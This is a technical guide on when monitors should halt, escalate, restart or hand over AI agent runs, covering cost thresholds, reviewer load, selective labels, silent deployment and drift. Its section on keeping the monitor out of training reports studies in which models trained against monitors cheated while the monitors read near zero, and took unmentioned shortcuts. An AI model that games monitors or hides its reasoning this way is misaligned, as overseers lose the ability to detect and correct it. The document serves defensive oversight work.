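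An operator might still want to halt on those alarms. By the earlier rule for pricing a harm stop, halting is worthwhile on average if the harm would cost more than 12.2 times as much as a false stop and the alarm comes in time to prevent it. If a false stop costs $20, the harm would have to cost more than $244. A leaked customer database would easily exceed that, but an unwanted edit that someone can reverse in a minute would not.

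## Choosing between continuing, escalating, restarting and stopping

When most alarms are false, an operator can avoid most false stops by having someone review each flagged run before stopping it. This works only if reviewers have enough time and the effort of reviewing is small compared with the harm from the mistakes it prevents.

### Two thresholds

As in the earlier rule for pricing a harm stop, let p be the probability of harm, F the cost of a false stop and M the cost of a missed one. Let R be the cost of a review, and suppose for now that reviewers never make mistakes. On average, continuing costs pM, stopping costs (1 − p)F and escalating costs R. Escalating is therefore cheapest when

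R/M < p < 1 − R/F.

The monitor sends a run to a reviewer if p, the probability of harm, falls within a middle range. It lets the run continue if p is below this range and stops it if p is above. If a false stop costs $20, the harm costs $10,000 and a review costs $5, the range runs from 0.05% to 75%. Without a reviewer, the operator would stop every run above 0.2%, so the reviewer handles most of the runs that the monitor would otherwise stop.

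The middle region disappears if R is more than FM/(F + M). That limit is $19.96 for this harm stop and $1.13 for the earlier futility stop, in which a false stop costs $18.80 and a missed one $1.20. A $5 human review is therefore never worth buying just to save computing costs. A stronger model that could judge the run for 10 cents and was always right would be worth consulting whenever the chance of failure was between 8% and 99.5%.

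Reviewer mistakes quickly narrow the range of harm probabilities in which escalating is the best choice. If reviewers miss 10% of harmful runs and wrongly halt 5% of harmless ones, that range is only 0.07% to 1.4%. Above 1.4%, halting the run is better than escalating it and risking that the reviewer misses a $10,000 loss.

A second review is also useful only if it catches mistakes that the first one makes. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tested a two-threshold rule for language models that review an agent's actions before they run. The reviewing model first read a short stretch of the run, then read a longer one only if its score fell between the thresholds. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, the rule clearly beat a single threshold on the short stretch in only two of six settings.

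### When reviewers run out of time

Suppose 80 runs a day fall in the middle region and the reviewers can handle 50. The operator can set R, the loss assigned to each review, above its true value until only 50 runs qualify. Raising R moves the two thresholds closer together, and if it rose far enough they would meet at F/(F + M), the threshold for a monitor with no reviewer. The reviews therefore go to runs for which stopping and continuing have similar expected losses.

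*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses a similar idea to limit the use of a monitor that takes a lot of compute. One of its strategies sends the monitor the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median, because it treats those as the cases the probe is least certain about. When harm is rare, though, the median run is clearly harmless, so the runs to send are those with scores near the stopping threshold.

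The limit has to apply to each day or shift. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that balancing people's work over a month differs from balancing it daily. A team that can review 50 runs a day can't keep up on a day with 200, even if the monthly average is 40.

Reviewers also become less reliable as they get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose reliability falls as escalations accumulate, so the threshold for escalating should depend on the reviewer's recent workload. In the example above, if tired reviewers missed 30% of harmful runs instead of 10%, the operator should halt outright at about 0.5% instead of 1.4%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. Above that limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents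 or bring in more reviewers.

### When to ask a stronger model for help

Escalating can also mean handing the task to a stronger model. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats the timing of this as an optimal stopping problem. A small model writes an answer step by step, and at each step it either continues or hands the task to a larger model. The decision depends on five quantities:

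- b, the belief, is the current probability that the small model's answer will be right.
- κ is the cost of another step.
- γ is the cost of help.
- L is the loss from a wrong final answer.
- q is the probability that the larger model answers correctly.

The belief that the small model will succeed starts at its usual success rate. Each new signal, such as a probe score or the model's uncertainty about its next token, updates that belief through a likelihood ratio, as in Wald's test. Both methods risk double-counting repeated signals.

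Handing over has an expected cost of γ + (1 − q)L, whatever the belief. At the last step T, the alternative is to give the small model's answer, so the lowest expected cost is

V_T(b) = min{γ + (1 − q)L, (1 − b)L}.

At any earlier step, the alternative is to pay for another step and decide again:

V_t(b) = min{γ + (1 − q)L, κ + E[V_{t+1}(b′)]},

where b′ is the belief after the next signal. Working backwards from the last step gives a threshold for each one, and the small model hands over when its belief is below the threshold. Shaikh proves that the best policy always has this form if the signals are independent.

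In a two-step example, a wrong answer costs $20, handing over to the larger model costs $3, and another step costs 40 cents. If the larger model is right 90% of the time, handing over has an expected cost of $3 + 0.1 × $20, or $5. At the last step, the small model should answer only if its belief that it is right is above 75%, because below that, answering has an expected cost of more than $5.

One step earlier, the belief is 60%. The next signal will be clear for 80% of answers that turn out right and 20% of those that turn out wrong.

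| Next signal | Probability | New belief | Best action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 56% | 86% | Answer | $2.86 |
| Flag | 44% | 27% | Hand over | $5.00 |

The average cost is $3.80, or $4.20 with the extra step. That is less than the $5 cost of help, so the small model should continue. Repeating the calculation for other beliefs gives a threshold of 49% at this step. Under a short-sighted rule that compares handing over now with finishing regardless, the threshold would be 77%, and the small model would hand over immediately at a cost of $5.

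The thresholds don't always rise towards the end. If each step uses a lot of resources, it can be best to hand over before taking another.

In Shaikh's 40-step simulation, the full recursion got 96.0% of answers right. The short-sighted rule handed over 62% of tasks at the first step and got 93.4% right at a higher cost. But a constant threshold tuned by trial got 95.8% right at the same cost as the recursion, so choosing one threshold by replay may be nearly as good and much simpler.

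Confident mistakes lowered accuracy more than the choice of rule did. When 30% of the wrong answers produced the same signals as right ones, accuracy with escalation fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The small model also escalated less often, because those wrong answers looked correct.

Shaikh also tested real models on 257 short programming tasks, using a constant threshold instead of the recursion. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and the larger one 80.9%. With handovers, the pair solved 74.7% and generated 2% fewer tokens than the small model alone, because the handovers cut some bad answers short. This comparison counts both models' tokens equally, but the larger model has nearly five times as many parameters and so needs far more computing per token.

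The larger model solved only 54 (56%) of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, so an operator who assumed that help works 81% of the time would ask for it too often. Both models failed the other 43 tasks, so giving up also has to be an option, which Shaikh's model leaves out. Adding it would change little while q is constant, because handing over and giving up would each have a fixed expected loss, and the option with the smaller loss would always be better. A policy needs both options when the larger model's chance of success falls along with the small model's.

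### When correcting an agent makes it worse

A monitor can also warn the agent or undo its last step, then let it carry on. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested both options using a critic, which is a small language model trained to predict failure. When the critic's estimate of the chance of failure exceeded 60%, the harness either rolled back the agent's latest action so it could try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The harness could intervene up to three times in a run of 15 actions.

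The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks outside its training data. There were only 21 such tasks, so it may have scored well partly by recognising which ones were hard. The table gives success rates without intervention and with the best of the four versions Vasudev and colleagues tried.

| Model | HotPotQA questions | GAIA assistant tasks | ALFWorld household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
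| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

MiniMax lost about 26 percentage points on HotPotQA even with the best version. The share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1% because repeated interventions used up its steps.

Interventions spoiled only runs in which the agent would otherwise have succeeded within its first two steps. In one case, Qwen immediately gave the right answer to a question about a Cantonese slang term, but after three interventions it gave the term in Chinese characters instead of the required English spelling.

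Better predictions would not have helped much. Qwen scored 57% on HotPotQA with no intervention, 51% when the critic intervened at its usual threshold, and 49% with interventions at random steps about as often as the critic's. Even a perfect critic that intervened only in failing runs would have raised the three models' scores by 4 to 8 points.

Whether correction helps overall depends on how many runs it rescues and how many it spoils. Let p now be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention recovers, and d the share of good runs that it disrupts. The change in the success rate is

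pr − (1 − p)d.

This is positive when pr + pd > d, which means

p > d/(r + d).

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, intervention recovered 12% of failing runs and disrupted 56% of good ones. At those rates, intervention raises the success rate only if the agent fails more than 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and intervention raised its success rate by 4.7 percentage points. But the rates and the gain come from the same runs, so their agreement only confirms the arithmetic. The full set of 202 tasks is a better test, and there the best version gained 2.8 points.

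The pilot's figures are consistent with 16 successes in 150 runs, with intervention disrupting nine of those successes. From those counts, the true disruption rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, which would put the threshold between 71% and 87%. A pilot of 50 tasks can easily be too small when the agent rarely succeeds, because it yields few successful runs in which to measure disruption.

This experiment tested correcting an agent mid-run, and its results don't apply to clean stopping. A stopped run can't recover, so r is zero and the rule would require a failure rate above 100%. Stopping never raises the success rate by itself, but it can save money or prevent harm, so the c/V rule or the threshold for harm applies instead.

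The results also don't suggest that stopping would have done less harm. On one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, the critic triggered at least three interventions on 78. Halting each run at the first trigger would have let at most 22 finish, although Qwen could answer 58 of the questions without intervention. The threshold was therefore far too low for a futility stop, regardless of the critic's AUROC.

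### What a fresh attempt would achieve

Restarting gives up the current run and spends the money on another attempt at the same task. Suppose a monitor catches a share h of failing runs and flags a share f of good ones, and a fresh attempt succeeds with probability s. A restart then recovers a failing run with probability hs and loses a good one with probability f(1 − s). Putting these in place of r and d gives the change in the success rate:

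phs − (1 − p)f(1 − s).

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, use this formula to show that the monitor's accuracy is not enough to determine whether restarting helps. If half of all runs fail and the monitor correctly classifies 90% of both good and bad runs, restarting flagged runs lowers the success rate by 5 points when fresh attempts never succeed and raises it by 35 points when they succeed 80% of the time.

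The monitor's score therefore isn't enough to choose an action. In the invented cases below, a success is worth $20. Finishing the run costs $1.20, a fresh attempt costs $2, and a stronger model costs $8. The table gives each action's chance of success, followed by its expected value minus its cost.

| Situation | Continue | Restart | Stronger model | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky attempt | 10%, $0.80 | 60%, **$10.00** | 80%, $8.00 | $0 |
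| Too hard for this model | 10%, $0.80 | 10%, $0.00 | 60%, **$4.00** | $0 |
| Too hard for both models | 5%, −$0.20 | 5%, −$1.00 | 20%, −$4.00 | **$0** |

A perfectly calibrated score would be the same in the first two rows, although the best action differs. Telling the two rows apart requires an estimate of the task's difficulty, so a score that mostly reflects difficulty can still help to choose between restarting and handing over.

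Difficulty also limits how often restarts can help. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted 150 software tasks eight times each, solving 77 every time and never solving 28. A monitor that mainly detects difficulty will raise most of its alarms on tasks like those 28, where another attempt would probably fail too.

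Shen and colleagues also measured when a restart becomes worthwhile. They resumed failed runs from many points, about 330 times per run, to estimate the chance of success at each point. Expected success rose from 0.44 to 0.57 when they restarted once a fresh attempt with the remaining budget had a clearly better chance than continuing. Restarting where a language model located the run's first mistake lowered expected success by 0.03 to 0.08. Hundreds of continuations per run take far too much compute for live use, but a monitor that needs less compute could learn to predict the chances of success estimated this way.

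Restarting after a fixed number of model calls is simpler, but the right number depends on the model. Jain and Vedam replayed a rule that restarted after 16 calls, out of a budget of 30. The rule gained 2.3 points with GPT-5.6 Luna, which they traced to a single failed attempt. With a DeepSeek model, which often succeeded only after the 16th call, the rule lost 42 points.

### Restarting with the earlier edits

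A failing run may still contain useful work. FailFast-RestartSmart, a system Wang and colleagues built for coding agents, tries to keep that work while discarding the reasoning that misled the agent. Its monitor reads text, not internal states, and raises no alarms during the first 20 steps. After an alarm, the same model starts again from the original code, with no memory of the first attempt. It can inspect the earlier edits and switch them on or off, and it is warned that they may be wrong.

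Wang and colleagues compared restarting with the edits available to a cold restart, which discards them. With Qwen3.6-27B and a monitor set to halt 25% of good runs, the success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8% when the edits were available and to 66.8% with a cold restart. Two other models gained 3 to 4 percentage points with the edits, but the advantage over a cold restart could have been due to chance.

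The benefit for Qwen3.6-27B came partly from repairing false stops. Of about 80 good runs that the monitor halted, 22 failed after a cold restart, compared with 7 when the edits were available. With the edits, each false stop therefore lost about a tenth of a success on average, instead of a whole one.

Restarting used 43.8% more tokens than running each task once, because every new attempt had a fresh budget. Each additional success used as many tokens as 8.4 ordinary runs, or 5.6 times the average for a success. If an additional success isn't worth that many tokens, the operator should use the monitor only to stop runs.

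### Handing over to a stronger model

SWE-Router decides early whether a cheap model should keep a coding task. The cheap model works for one to four turns, and a 7-billion-parameter model then reads the partial run and estimates its chance of success. If the estimate is too low, a stronger model starts again from the original request.

*SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) paired DeepSeek-v3.2 with Gemini 3 Pro. On 500 software tasks, DeepSeek solved 62.4% for $22.60 in total, and Gemini solved 70.4% for $391.30. Always using Gemini therefore cost about $9 per additional task solved, which good routing should reduce.

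Son and colleagues scored routing between a cheaper and a stronger model on a scale where 1 means matching the stronger model's success rate at the cheaper model's cost. Deciding from the request alone scored 0.627, and deciding after two turns scored 0.780. However, the AUROC for predicting the cheaper model's success was 0.620 from the request alone and 0.605 after two turns. They conclude that predictive accuracy is only loosely related to routing performance. This is plausible because a router also benefits from finding tasks that only one of the two models can solve.

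The improvement could also be noise. The routing score divides by the performance gap between the models, and an 8-point gap on this 100-task test is about eight tasks, so a few different outcomes could change the score substantially. On a second test set, the gain from waiting nearly disappeared with DeepSeek as the cheap model and reversed with GPT-5 mini.

Researchers disagree about what the next model should receive. Son and colleagues pass on only the original request, because a weak model's reasoning can bias a stronger one towards the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues avoided text summaries for a similar reason. Shaikh recommends handing over the partial reasoning, tool results and evidence, but the programming test did not compare this with a clean start. Until someone makes that comparison, it seems safer to pass on files and test results that the next model can check, and to leave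 out the earlier explanation of what went wrong.

### Halting without leaving a mess

Stopping an agent can do damage if it interrupts a change that only works when complete. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and has deleted half of them from the old one. Ending its process then could leave neither database usable.

The harness should first pause the run between actions, letting any tool call in progress finish and holding the next one. Programs the agent started earlier may still be running. For a harm stop, the harness should pause those too and withdraw the agent's access to outside systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists revoking tool access and rolling back staged actions (changes the agent has prepared but not yet applied) among the powers reviewers need.

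The next step is to save the conversation, the files and the pending tool call before anyone changes them. A log of commands is not enough to rebuild the state later. When Shen and colleagues reran the recorded commands from 94 coding runs, only 70 reproduced the original results exactly. A snapshot of the agent's working environment is more reliable, but it doesn't include outside systems, so the harness also needs a list of the emails the agent has already sent and the payments and database changes it has made.

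After a halt, someone has to decide whether to undo the unfinished work or complete it. Code edits are usually easier to undo than payments because they can sit on a separate branch. If a payment has gone through but the order wasn't recorded, someone may need to refund the payment or create the missing record. The operator should work out these steps before giving the agent access to such systems, because an agent halted on suspicion of harm shouldn't be left to do the cleanup.

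A futility stop can be worth delaying until the agent finishes its current edit. Wang and colleagues compared saving the edits as soon as the alarm went off with waiting until five steps had passed without a new edit. Of the roughly 80 good runs that the monitor halted, 15 failed after the restart when the edits were saved immediately, compared with 7 when the monitor waited. Waiting uses more tokens, and it would be a mistake if the edit itself were dangerous.

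Finally, the user needs to know what happened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that every flag include the evidence, the available options, why software can't decide alone, what is paused and what will resume it. For the database move, the flag might report that the monitor paused the run before another deletion, that 4,000 of 8,000 records are now only in the new database, and that the user can restore them or approve the rest of the move. It should also include a deadline and what will happen if nobody replies, since a half-finished move can't stay paused indefinitely.

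## Testing the rule in use and keeping it valid

A stopping rule that did well on recorded runs can still fail on live ones. An operator can limit the damage by first replaying the rule on recorded runs, then running it silently on live runs, and then giving it limited authority to stop them.

### From replay to real stops

Replay takes little compute and includes the outcome of every run, even those the monitor would have halted. It works well for a rule that only stops runs, because a monitored run and an unmonitored one are identical until the stop. It can't be used to tell what an agent would do after a warning or a rollback, since the recording contains only what happened without one. Replay also leaves out practical effects of live use. Ruan and colleagues, for example, reported savings in generated tokens but did not measure waiting time or dollars.

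During silent operation, the monitor scores live runs and logs each stop it would have made, but doesn't stop any run. This shows the operator how well the rule works on current tasks and whether scores arrive in time to act on them. Replaying the runs afterwards and comparing the new scores with the live ones can reveal faults in how the live system reads internal states. A harm monitor should run silently only in a test environment or behind existing protections, because otherwise the operator would be letting the harm happen.

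The operator can learn what happens after a stop only by actually stopping runs. Users may resubmit halted tasks, which would cancel the savings, and cleanup may take longer than expected. The operator can start with tasks where a false stop does little harm and make each stop a pause that a person can lift. If a futility monitor then stops far more runs in a day than it would have stopped during the silent stage, it should return to silent operation automatically.

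### A silent phase in practice

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes these stages for a monitor that reads the digests and other text an agent system sends its user. The monitor looks for plausible text that conceals an error, such as an analysis built from captured error pages. It doesn't halt runs, but a monitor that does could easily have the same faults.

In replay, the monitor's fixed rules caught all six failures of known kinds and none of four new kinds. Wu had written the rules from past incidents, so the perfect score on known failures was unsurprising. On its first live run, while still silent, the monitor flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources repeated for legitimate reasons, a false alarm it would have raised every day. Wu fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm.

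Before giving the monitor authority, Wu tested the switch and found that it didn't work, because the program that launched the monitor never loaded the file containing the setting. The monitor would have stayed silent indefinitely. Wu also found that the monitor's automated tests had been writing made-up failures into its live records for about two months. On the monitor's first day with authority, another fault kept its alarms from affecting the system's quality scores, although the reports stated that they did. An operator can catch faults like these by sending a known bad run through the live system and checking that it pauses.

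The monitor raised no alarms during the 12 observed days when it had authority to halt the agent. Wu therefore reports its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) as undefined rather than 100%. A period with many good runs and no alarms puts an upper limit on the false-stop rate, but it gives evidence about whether the monitor catches failures only if some failures occurred.

### The outcomes that stopping hides

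Once a monitor starts stopping runs, the operator loses the evidence needed to judge the monitor, because a false stop looks the same as a correct one. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of lending, where a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as

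Y = Z × Y*,

where Y* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if anyone gets to observe it. For an agent, Z is 1 if the run finishes and Y* is 1 if it would succeed. A good run that the monitor halts therefore has Y = 0, the same as a failure. If the operator's database stores halted runs as failures, the monitor will appear never to make a false stop.

Leaving halted runs out of the data doesn't help much. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the data include every relevant factor. If a monitor halts every run above a threshold, reweighting the finished runs can't correct the bias, because none of them are above the threshold.

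The gap also distorts recalibration. Suppose a threshold halts 5% of good runs, and the operator later resets it to halt 5% of the good runs that finished. Those runs all scored below the old threshold, so the new one must be lower, and it halts 9.8% of all good runs. After four such resets, the threshold halts 22.6% of all good runs, although every calibration appeared to hit 5%.

### Letting some flagged runs finish

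When harm is not at stake, the operator can recover the missing outcomes by letting a random share of flagged runs finish. Suppose a futility monitor flags 200 runs, and the operator lets each one continue with 20% probability. Of the 40 that continue, 4 succeed. The table gives 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals, and its last row assumes 1,300 unflagged runs succeeded in the same period.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
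|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged runs that would succeed | 10% | 2.8% to 23.7% |
| Good runs among the 200 flagged | 20 | 6 to 47 |
| Good runs among the 160 halted | 16 | 4 to 38 |
| Share of all good runs that the monitor flags | 1.5% | 0.4% to 3.5% |

The first row matters more than the low false-stop rate, about 1.5%, for deciding whether the stops are worth making. In the earlier example, finishing a run cost $1.20 and a success was worth $20, so a stop made sense only if the chance of success was 6% or less. At those prices, finishing the 40 continued runs cost $48 and produced successes worth $80, so the operator did better by ignoring the flags.

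But the interval includes 6%, so 40 runs are too few to be sure. If 20 of 200 continued runs had succeeded, the interval would be 6.2% to 15.0%, which just rules out 6%. Collecting 200 continued runs would take 1,000 flags, which is still much less work than a randomised comparison of success rates with and without the monitor. Detecting a drop from 70% to 68% that way, with the usual 80% power, takes about 8,400 runs in each group, because most of those runs never come near the threshold.

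The operator has to choose at random which flagged runs to continue. The estimates in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* assume that whether an outcome is missing depends only on recorded information, and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. Random selection guarantees both. A person choosing which runs to continue will probably pick the promising ones, and their success rate will be too high to represent the rest. The operator should also make the random choice only once per run, at the first flag, and let a chosen run continue to the end even if the monitor flags it again.

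The share can vary with the score. Runs just above the threshold are the most likely false stops, so the operator might continue 40% of those and 10% of the others. Each observed success then counts as one divided by its run's chance of continuing:

estimated good runs among those flagged = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if continued run i succeeded and πᵢ is the probability with which the operator continued it. A success from the 40% group counts as 2.5 and one from the 10% group as 10. The same weights prevent the threshold from creeping downward at each recalibration, because they put the missing high-scoring good runs back into the sample.

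### When a flagged run must not continue

An operator can't check whether an agent would have deleted a database by letting it do so. Doctors face a similar limit. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients. Treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed, and those decisions may depend on the same prognosis that the model is meant to provide, so the study uses experts' judgments of what would have happened. Reviewers could judge an agent's held tool call in the same way, or the operator could resume a copy of the run in a test environment with fake accounts and data.

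Differences between reviewers can provide some real outcomes too. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) starts from the observation that a missing outcome might have been available if someone else had made the decision. Suppose an operator assigns flagged runs at random to a strict reviewer, who halts half of them, and a lenient one, who halts a fifth. The lenient reviewer will approve some runs of a kind the strict one would have halted, and their outcomes show whether the extra strictness was justified. This provides no outcomes for runs that both would halt. It also exposes the system to whatever the lenient reviewer misses, so the operator shouldn't make anyone more lenient just to collect data.

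### A threshold that did not carry over

A threshold can fail on new tasks even if the monitor ranks runs as well as before. The main version of StopLoss halted far more good Pro runs than its 5% target allowed, and other monitors were affected too. Liang and colleagues kept the thresholds of six monitors fixed across both sets of software tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent.

| Monitor | AUROC, Verified | AUROC, Pro | False stops, Verified | False stops, Pro |
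|---|---|---|---|---|
| StopLoss, main version | 0.622 | 0.614 | 1.0% | 27.8% |
| StopLoss on Qwen3-8B | 0.605 | 0.621 | 2.3% | 16.0% |
| StopLoss on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.612 | 0.620 | 1.0% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.633 | 0.657 | 8.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.651 | 10.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.600 | 0.639 | 9.2% | 12.5% |

AUROC rose slightly for five of the six monitors on the Pro tasks and barely changed for the other, but false stops rose for all six. A general rise in scores could explain this, because it would push more good runs over the threshold without changing the ranking.

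Liang and colleagues suggest that false stops were more common on Pro partly because longer runs were checked more often. Successful runs had a median of 16 tool steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, so with checks at steps 5, 8, 11 and 14, the median run was checked four times on Pro and three times on Verified. If each check were equally likely to halt a good run, a fourth would raise a 1.0% false-stop rate only to about 1.3%. Some runs are much longer than the median, but most of the increase probably came from higher scores on good Pro runs, a cause Liang and colleagues also propose.

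A short silent phase would probably have exposed the problem. With a false-stop rate of 27.8%, the monitor had an 85% chance of flagging at least four of the first 20 good Pro runs, compared with under 2% at the intended rate of 5%.

### What to redo after a change

Ruan and colleagues advise updating the probe, the thresholds and the whole-run limit with new labelled data whenever the distribution of runs shifts, and they warn that the best layer may also change. They did not test whether a probe works in a new environment without retraining. Following their advice is the safe choice, but some shifts require less work.

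| What changed | What to redo |
|---|---|
| The agent's model | Everything, starting with the choice of layer |
| Tools, standing instructions or type of task | Within-task AUROC and thresholds, plus the probe if AUROC has dropped |
| Check schedule or step limit | Thresholds |
| Serving software | Scores on a stored set of runs, and thresholds if those scores have moved |
| Value of a success or price of computing | The error limit, then thresholds |

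A new model needs a new probe, even if only the version number has changed, because the same activation values may no longer mean the same thing. While the operator collects runs from the new model, the futility monitor should go back to running silently, without halting the agent. It is safer to keep the old harm monitor as a trigger for review, alongside any protections that don't depend on internal states.

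### Watching for drift

Runs can also change without anyone intending it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) studies drift in fraud detection, where it can take weeks to learn whether a transaction was genuine. The inputs can change, the overall share of bad cases can change, or the same inputs can start to lead to different outcomes. In tests on about 590,000 transactions, monitoring without outcome data detected changes in the inputs every time. It missed a change in outcomes when the inputs stayed the same, and no method can detect such a change without outcome data. An agent's operator would face this problem if a website changed a hidden rule and runs that look the same as before began to fail.

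A common measure of change is the population stability index, which compares the share of scores in each of several bands:

PSI = Σ (nowᵢ − thenᵢ) × ln(nowᵢ/thenᵢ).

Solozobov notes that financial firms usually treat an index above 0.2 as a significant shift, but that this limit has no theoretical basis. It can be too high for a stopping rule. Suppose that at calibration the highest score was low in 70% of runs, medium in 25% and above the threshold in 5%, and that the shares are now 55%, 30% and 15%. The monitor now flags three times as many runs, yet the index is only 0.16. The operator should therefore also track the share of runs flagged at each check and in each group of tasks.

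A rise in flags may mean that the agent is failing more often or that the monitor is flagging more good runs. The flagged runs that were randomly allowed to continue help to distinguish the two. If 10% of them succeeded before the rise and 10% still do, the agent has probably got worse. If 40% now succeed, the monitor is flagging more good runs and needs recalibrating. Checking this success rate every week is a sequential test, so the repeated looks raise the risk of a false alarm. An operator can control that risk with an e-process.

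### Keeping the monitor out of training

Training the agent to avoid high scores can make it behave better, but it can also teach the agent to behave just as badly in ways the monitor doesn't detect. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor of its written reasoning could improve behaviour when the training pressure was light. More recent results show why a developer can't rely on this.

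Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained models to write code in a setting where cheating was easy, using penalties from monitors that had passed a test on recorded answers. With two of the monitors, the typical reading after training was zero whether a model cheated on about a tenth of its answers or nearly all of them. The third monitor, a probe, read near zero from the start because the training setup applied it at a different point in the text from where it had passed the test. All the models trained with it ended up cheating on nearly every answer. Low readings can therefore mean good behaviour, hidden bad behaviour or a broken monitor.

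Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar effect when training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled. The training run was small, was not part of any released model, and concerned written reasoning rather than internal states. Zhou and Tao cite other experiments in which models learned to evade monitors of internal states while behaving as before.

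Training can also favour low monitor scores without penalising high ones, as happens when a developer trains the next version of an agent only on runs that the monitor let through. The randomly continued runs should therefore go into the training pool on the same terms as the others. After any training, the developer needs a check that was not used in the training, such as hidden tests of the agent's work, before trusting the monitor's readings again.

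### What trial committees can lend

Clinical trials often separate the people who run the trial from those who judge whether it should continue. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a committee that regularly reviews the accumulating data and recommends whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. The company running the trial sets up the committee, which should be independent of the company. Its members should see results on both safety and benefit, because neither can be interpreted without the other.

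A committee can't meet for every agent run, but it can oversee the monitor. The FDA makes a similar allowance for short trials, where a committee may be impractical unless the trial pauses at set points, such as before each dose increase. The natural times to review a monitor are before it first stops a run and before each extension of its authority. At each review, the committee should see the false stops alongside the failures and harms the monitor detected.

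The operator should set the rules before looking at the data. Wu wrote down three conditions for giving the monitor authority: no recurring false alarm left unfixed, either a confirmed catch or a clean silent period, and almost no running cost on days without alarms. Wu also decided in advance which days would count. That decision later excluded the monitor's first day with authority, because the day's record lacked the field showing which mode the monitor was in. The operator should also decide beforehand what would end a stopping rule's authority, such as evidence that more than 6% of flagged runs would have succeeded.

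Fixing rules in advance gives less protection when the same people write them, apply them and report the results, as happened in Wu's project. A reviewer from another team can hold the certification runs until the rule is final and decide disputed outcomes without seeing the scores.

Reviewers will sometimes overrule the monitor. When they do, the operator should record who overruled it, the score at the time and the reason, before anyone knows how the run ended. If reviewers often give the same reason and those runs usually succeed, the reviewers are probably using information that the monitor doesn't capture. The record also lets the operator separate these runs from the ones continued at random, so the reviewers' choices don't bias the estimate of false stops.
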